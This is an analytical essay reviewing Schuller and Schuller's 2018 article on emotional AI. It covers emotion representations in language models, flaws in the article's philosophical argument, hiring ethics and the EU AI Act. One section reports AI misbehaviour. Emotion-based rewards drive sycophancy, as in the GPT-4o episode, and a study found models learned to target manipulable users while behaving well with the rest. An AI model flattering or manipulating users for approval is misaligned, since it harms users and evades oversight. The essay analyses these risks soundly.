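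Schuller and Schuller wanted researchers to build chosen emotion concepts into a machine. Language models instead acquired their emotional skills mainly from human text, without a separate emotion module, which counts against that plan. The way they learned fits better with the idea that emotion should not be an isolated add-on, since these models handle emotion with the same network they use for everything else.

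According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), researchers at Anthropic identified 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, such as curiosity, frustration and desperation, in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The representations followed the emotional tone of the conversation, and manipulating them changed the model's behaviour. The researchers concluded that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of perception and behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion, but they did not claim that Claude feels these emotions.

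The manipulation matters because a pattern could accompany an emotional conversation without affecting what the model does. But a causal role isn't enough to make the pattern the model's own emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that human text is full of relations among fear, anger and joy, and a model uses those concepts to predict text. A novelist can likewise use the concept of terror to write a frightened character while feeling calm. The same work warns that such findings apply to particular models and methods, and that these methods may miss more complicated mechanisms.

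It proposes looking instead for states that track the system's own history and circumstances, beyond what the emotion concepts in the system's training data explain. For example, a model might have a counterpart of the voice assistant's frustration variable, which would rise with the model's own failures whatever the text was about. Such a variable would be much closer to the augmentation Schuller and Schuller had in mind.

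Their thesis also needs evidence that such states are useful. Researchers could weaken the emotion representations and measure how well the model then writes code or solves equations. If it did worse, and an equally large change to unrelated representations didn't cause the same harm, the case for emotion in general intelligence would be much stronger than it was in 2018. If only its tone changed, the representations would be useful mainly for talking about emotion.

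### The argument that machines could have emotions

Schuller and Schuller call the question of whether AI will have emotions "largely a philosophical question" and give it less than a page. They say that feelings and emotions are clearly distinct, without explaining the distinction, and that even simulated emotions "might still fulfill the purpose". They then quote famous statements about AI. Set out as an argument, the passage runs roughly as follows:

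1. A machine that behaves as intelligently as a human is as intelligent as a human (attributed to Alan Turing, 1950). The same could apply to emotion.
2. A machine can simulate every feature of intelligence (John McCarthy, 1956).
3. A system that manipulates symbols has everything it needs for general intelligent action (Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, 1976).
4. A computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states (John Searle, 1980).
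5. So experts broadly believe that AI systems can achieve AEI.

The question was about having emotions, but the conclusion is about an ability. The first three premises, if true, would support that conclusion. Only the fourth bears directly on whether a machine could have mental states. The original sources give all four premises less support than the article suggests.

The sentence that the article puts in quotation marks is a later paraphrase of Turing's 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, in which he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine could feel pleasure at its successes or grief at its failures. Turing replied in the paper that we can't directly check other people's feelings either, and normally give them the benefit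 of the doubt. But he accepted that consciousness was mysterious and thought his own question could be answered without solving that mystery, so his test is a poor basis for a claim about feeling.

The McCarthy quotation is nearly accurate but omits two qualifications. McCarthy wrote the proposal in 1955 with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, for a workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer. They offered the statement as the study's starting "conjecture", and said that a machine could "in principle" simulate every feature of intelligence. Schuller and Schuller infer that McCarthy "seemed convinced" that AEI was achievable, but the proposal doesn't discuss emotion. In a 1995 paper on robot consciousness, McCarthy argued that people could give robots humanlike emotions, but that doing so would take special effort and be a bad idea.

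Newell and Simon also presented their statement as a hypothesis to be tested by evidence. The hypothesis is about intelligent action, by which they meant behaviour that suits a system's goals and adapts to its surroundings. Someone could accept it and still deny that such a system feels anything.

The most serious mistake is presenting Searle as a supporter of "strong AI". The quoted words come from his 1980 paper, *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, where they describe the view he set out to refute. Schuller and Schuller write that he "postulated" it and count him towards the "broad expert belief" in their conclusion.

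In Searle's Chinese room argument, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The answers convince people outside that they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the person understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding, pain or love, just as simulating a storm on a computer doesn't make anything wet. He accepted that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, but he held that it would need the right causal powers as well as the right program.

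Many philosophers reject this argument. One common reply is that the whole system, including the rules, understands Chinese even though the person inside does not. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, could argue that a machine with all the functions of fear would be afraid. Either of these serious positions would have supported Schuller and Schuller's case better than quoting an opponent as if he agreed with them.

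Schuller and Schuller mention one objection, that "real" emotion needs a body and a physical connection to the world. They reply that robots already have pain sensors, citing the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A sensor can register damage and make a robot withdraw its arm, which is part of what pain does in animals, but it does not follow that the robot feels pain. The spacecraft agent of Hernández-Marcos and Ros has no body, but it illustrates the same gap between function and feeling. Its "distress" tracks its own rewards and prospects, as agent-level emotion should, but few people would conclude that it suffers when it is about to crash.

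Li and colleagues are more careful about this than the 2018 article. They say at the start that artificial emotion does not imply humanlike feeling, and concede at the end that it is hard to verify whether an AI has emotions.

Schuller and Schuller remark that an AI could "suppress its emotion". This matters in practice for language models, whether or not they feel anything. A representation of desperation might be strongly active and affect a model's choices while its text remained calm, and someone who read only the text would miss this. Li and colleagues say that current AI systems lack the ability to report their own emotional states truthfully.

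## Ethical questions and the article's reception

Ethics comes up only in the last two sentences of the article, where Schuller and Schuller expect AEI to have "a range of ethical, legal, and societal implications". They want developers to deal with these "from a technical point of view", by making systems auditable, accountable, explainable, reliable and responsible. They don't define these five properties or name any of the implications. They never mention consent, surveillance, bias or manipulation, although they list monitoring among the uses of AEI.

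None of the article's 25 references is mainly about ethics. A nine-page overview has to leave things out, but earlier work on the subject was available. The article's history of the field includes HUMAINE, a European research network on emotion and machines, whose 2011 handbook has several chapters on ethics. Picard also co-wrote a paper on privacy and emotion sensors in 2004.

### Five properties and a job interview

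In their 2021 review, the Schullers named job interviews as one use. Suppose a company records every applicant, software scores each voice for enthusiasm and calm, and only the top third reach the next round. The five properties might then mean the following.

| Property | What it could mean here | Harm it would reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Auditable | Outsiders can test the software on different groups of speakers | Unnoticed low scores for non-native speakers |
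| Accountable | A named manager answers for each rejection | Applicants with nobody to complain to |
| Explainable | Applicants learn what lowered their score | Mistakes that nobody can contest |
| Reliable | Scores are accurate and don't depend on the microphone | Arbitrary rejections |
| Responsible | The company limits what it records and keeps | Later misuse of the recordings |

These would be real improvements, but software that judges individuals is hard to make reliable. Suppose the company wants to screen out people who turn hostile under pressure, and 50 of 1,000 applicants would. Software that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag 40 hostile applicants and 95 harmless ones, so about 70% of its rejections will be mistakes. A call centre that only wants to know how many callers were angry last week could correct for errors like these, because it doesn't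 need to judge each caller correctly.

Batliner, Hantke and Schuller, in *Ethics and Good Practice in Computational Paralinguistics*, similarly distinguish decisions about individuals from monitoring. (Computational paralinguistics is the computer analysis of how people speak or write, rather than what they say.) They add that matching the human error rate is not enough for immediate decisions about individuals, since the machine's errors may be more serious than a person's.

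Several objections would remain even if the software had all five properties. An applicant who needs the job can't freely refuse the analysis, however well the company explains it. Greater accuracy makes the privacy problem worse, because the software may detect grief or illness that is none of the employer's business. The score may also be irrelevant, since someone who is nervous in an interview may be calm at work. A strict definition of "reliable" could require scores to predict job performance, which would answer the last objection but not the other two.

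Applicants would also have a reason to perform for the software. In 2021 the Schullers imagined a speaker adding inaudible noise so that an AI interviewer would mistake rudeness for friendliness.

The word "responsible" could cover all of these objections if it meant that developers should refuse to sell such software for hiring. But that is a decision about how the software is used, which developers can't settle by adding a technical feature. The phrase "from a technical point of view" is therefore the weakest part of the article's ethical statement.

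### A user's mood as a reward

Another risk comes from the Schullers' suggestion in the 2021 review that an AI could learn from its conversations by treating a user's positive emotion as a reward and a negative one as a penalty. A speech interface might use this feedback from thousands or millions of users to get better at simulating empathy.

Suppose a user asks an assistant about a business plan that will lose money. The assistant gets 1 point if the user sounds pleased and loses 1 point if not. An honest answer pleases 20% of users, so it averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points. Flattery pleases 90%, so it averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Training on these points will make flattery more common, even though nobody intended this and the emotion recognition works perfectly. The user's losses come months later, too late to affect the reward.

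Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), it wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the usual evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

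The episode shows that the problem can get past a large developer's tests, but the ratings were only one of several changes, so user approval alone may not have caused it. A reward based on emotion could be harder to control than one based on ratings, because people choose whether to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down but reveal some emotion in almost every sentence they speak.

Pleasing a user becomes manipulation when the system learns to exploit a weakness. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with the rest, a pattern that would hardly show in an average satisfaction score.

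In *Feeling Machines*, a position paper on emotional AI, Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025) also worry about dependence. Companion chatbots are always available, usually affirm the user and rarely disagree. When the company behind Replika removed some of the companion app's features, users reported feeling grief and betrayal. Chavan and colleagues want users to know that they are dealing with a machine, but concede that even people who fully understand this can become deeply attached to the chatbot. Explainability, one of the article's five properties, would therefore only partly address the problem.

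Assistants can still use emotion as feedback. One that notices a user is confused can explain again, as a good teacher does. The danger comes from making the user's mood the goal. Developers can reduce this danger by also rewarding accuracy, following up on outcomes and testing for flattery before release.

### Björn Schuller's later work on ethics

The paper by Batliner and colleagues, published online in September 2020, goes much further than the 2018 article. Its rules of good practice cover a project from start to finish. The first is basic honesty. Researchers should then choose representative data, compare new methods on shared datasets, decide whether the system will judge individuals or monitor groups, make its results interpretable, and report them in terms the public can understand.

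Some of the rules correct mistakes that are easy to make when interpreting emotion. In one experiment, the amount of overlapping speech predicted conflict slightly better than a set of 6,373 acoustic features. But overlap signals conflict mainly in what the authors call the "Anglo" style of conversation, while in the "Latin" style it signals interest. Software trained on the Anglo style could therefore mistake interest for conflict.

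Batliner and colleagues also warn of a "Closed World Fallacy". A program may separate people with Parkinson's disease from healthy speakers in an experiment, but its accuracy will drop in the general population, which also includes people with depression, Alzheimer's disease and other conditions that affect speech. The researchers accept that a less accurate system can be the more ethical choice if people can interpret its results.

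They go beyond the article mainly by judging applications by their purpose. They consider it mostly good to detect a caller's anger in order to help, but mostly bad to use an agent's unfriendly tone as grounds for dismissal. The dismissal is unjust if the software misjudged the agent, and even a correct reading may violate the agent's privacy. Even a therapeutic game for autistic children can do harm, because a faulty recogniser might teach them awkward expressions and leave them more isolated.

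On hiring, they call the performance claimed by companies selling voice-based personality tests "more than doubtful". The Schullers' 2021 review mentions emotion analysis in recruitment without such a warning. Hantke and Björn Schuller both gave audEERING as an affiliation, so their criticism of vendors was somewhat unexpected.

Batliner and colleagues also acknowledge a conflict between privacy and scrutiny. Small companies in the field rarely release their data or algorithms, so outsiders can't check their claims. Publishing speech data would allow such checks but expose the speakers to more risk. Batliner and colleagues favour open data and shared competitions, but say that privacy and scrutiny can only be balanced because the conflict between them can't be solved.

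In 2023 Batliner, Björn Schuller and several co-authors followed this with a taxonomy of applications. It classifies them by such things as the data they use and the design of the system, and relates each to an "ethical grid" based on four principles from medical ethics:

- beneficence, doing good;
- non-maleficence, avoiding harm;
- autonomy, respecting people's own decisions;
- justice, treating people fairly.

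The interview software does badly on this grid because applicants have little autonomy, the risk of unfair rejection is high, and the employer gets most of the benefit. The same software would do much better if these applicants used it for voice training and nobody else saw the results.

The taxonomy also comes with a warning about ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language without changing what it does. The 2018 article's five adjectives are vulnerable to this because a vendor could use them all in its marketing. The grid is more demanding, but it doesn't settle how much loss of autonomy a given benefit justifies, and it can't force anyone to stop.

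### The case for bans and the developers' reply

Critics of emotion recognition argue that it does harm however accurate it is, because decisions based on wrong readings are arbitrary and correct readings take away people's control over what they reveal about themselves. Applicants, employees and pupils are poorly placed to refuse in either case.

The evidence on accuracy strengthens the first half of this argument. In a 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues questioned inferences about emotion from faces. A researcher interviewed in NYU Steinhardt's *Alexa am I happy* raises the same doubt about voices, saying there is no scientific consensus that AI can recognise emotion reliably. The researcher adds that Microsoft had committed to removing emotion recognition from its facial recognition products for the same reasons. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, called in 2019 for a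 ban on using the technology in important decisions about people's lives.

The NYU researcher also disagrees with the Schullers about how far the technology had spread. Companies were proposing voice analysis for recruitment, loans and mental health screening, but to the researcher's knowledge few had used it outside call centres. If so, there was still time to set limits before businesses came to depend on it.

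Public opinion gives the critics some support. In the survey reported in *On manipulation by emotional AI*, a majority of UK adults were uncomfortable with most of ten uses of the technology. The least popular was using deepfakes and social media bots to make political and social messages more emotionally powerful; 59% were uncomfortable with this and 19% were comfortable. But this is an extreme case, and it is weak evidence of how people feel about a patient voice assistant.

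Developers can reply that human interviewers already judge applicants by their voices, often with biases that nobody records, while software can at least be tested. Batliner and colleagues concede that a voice-based score, used as one criterion among several, might at best do no more harm than a recruiter's personal likes and dislikes. They also oppose giving up research, arguing that if careful scientists stopped collecting data, the field would be left to "less serious players".

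The point about research is persuasive, and a ban on particular uses would still allow research. The comparison with human interviewers is weaker. The software usually adds its errors to theirs, and a popular product could reject the same person at every company that uses it, while a biased recruiter affects only one employer's applicants. The critics therefore have the better case on hiring, but their argument is much weaker where people choose the technology themselves and can stop using it.

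### The European Union's rules

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, or selling it for that purpose. The Act's preamble cites doubts about the science and the imbalance of power at work and in education, which are similar to the critics' objections.

Article 5 exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons from the ban. The ban also doesn't cover software that reads only typed words, because the Act limits emotion recognition to biometric data, such as a face or voice. The Act doesn't count pain and fatigue as emotions, so a system may warn a tired pilot or lorry driver.

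The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply the ban to recruitment, so the interview software above would be illegal in the EU. The guidelines also prohibit call centres from tracking their employees' emotions, with some exceptions for training that doesn't affect the employee's job. They don't extend the ban to tracking customers' emotions, so it doesn't seem to cover the joint product of Spitch and audEERING, which analyses callers.

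Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations that legally use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, except in some law enforcement. The Act also lists emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings requirements for risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. These were due in August 2026 as well, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as emotion recognition, and the later one to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

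The high-risk requirements resemble the article's five properties quite closely. For call centres and similar uses, EU lawmakers thus relied on roughly the approach Schuller and Schuller had recommended, but they decided it wasn't enough for work and education.

### How other researchers have used the article

As of May 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 106 works that cite the article. That is a respectable number for a magazine overview, though works cite articles for many different reasons.

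Two examples show some of the range, though they are too few to represent all 106 citing works. Schlegel and colleagues use the article as background for their claim about human-level accuracy. The Schullers cite it in their 2021 review to support the prediction that emotionally intelligent AI will improve itself through real conversations. Neither work examines the article's argument that emotion belongs at the core of AI.

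Zall and colleagues come closest to adopting the three-part scheme. They list the article in their references and divide emotional intelligence into understanding emotion, affective cognition and expressing emotion, which roughly match recognition, augmentation and generation. But they credit the division to "prior research" in general and cite other works for each part. The resemblance may come from the article or from the wider literature, where similar divisions go back at least to Salovey and Mayer.

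Serious engagement with the central argument is harder to find. Li and colleagues address the same question in their 2025 survey, but Björn Schuller co-wrote it, so it is poor evidence that the article influenced others.

The critics of emotion recognition discussed above object to the technology and its uses. Nobody seems to have published criticism of the article itself, perhaps because an overview without new data gives other researchers little to replicate or refute. Even so, it is surprising that nobody seems to have corrected the Searle quotation.
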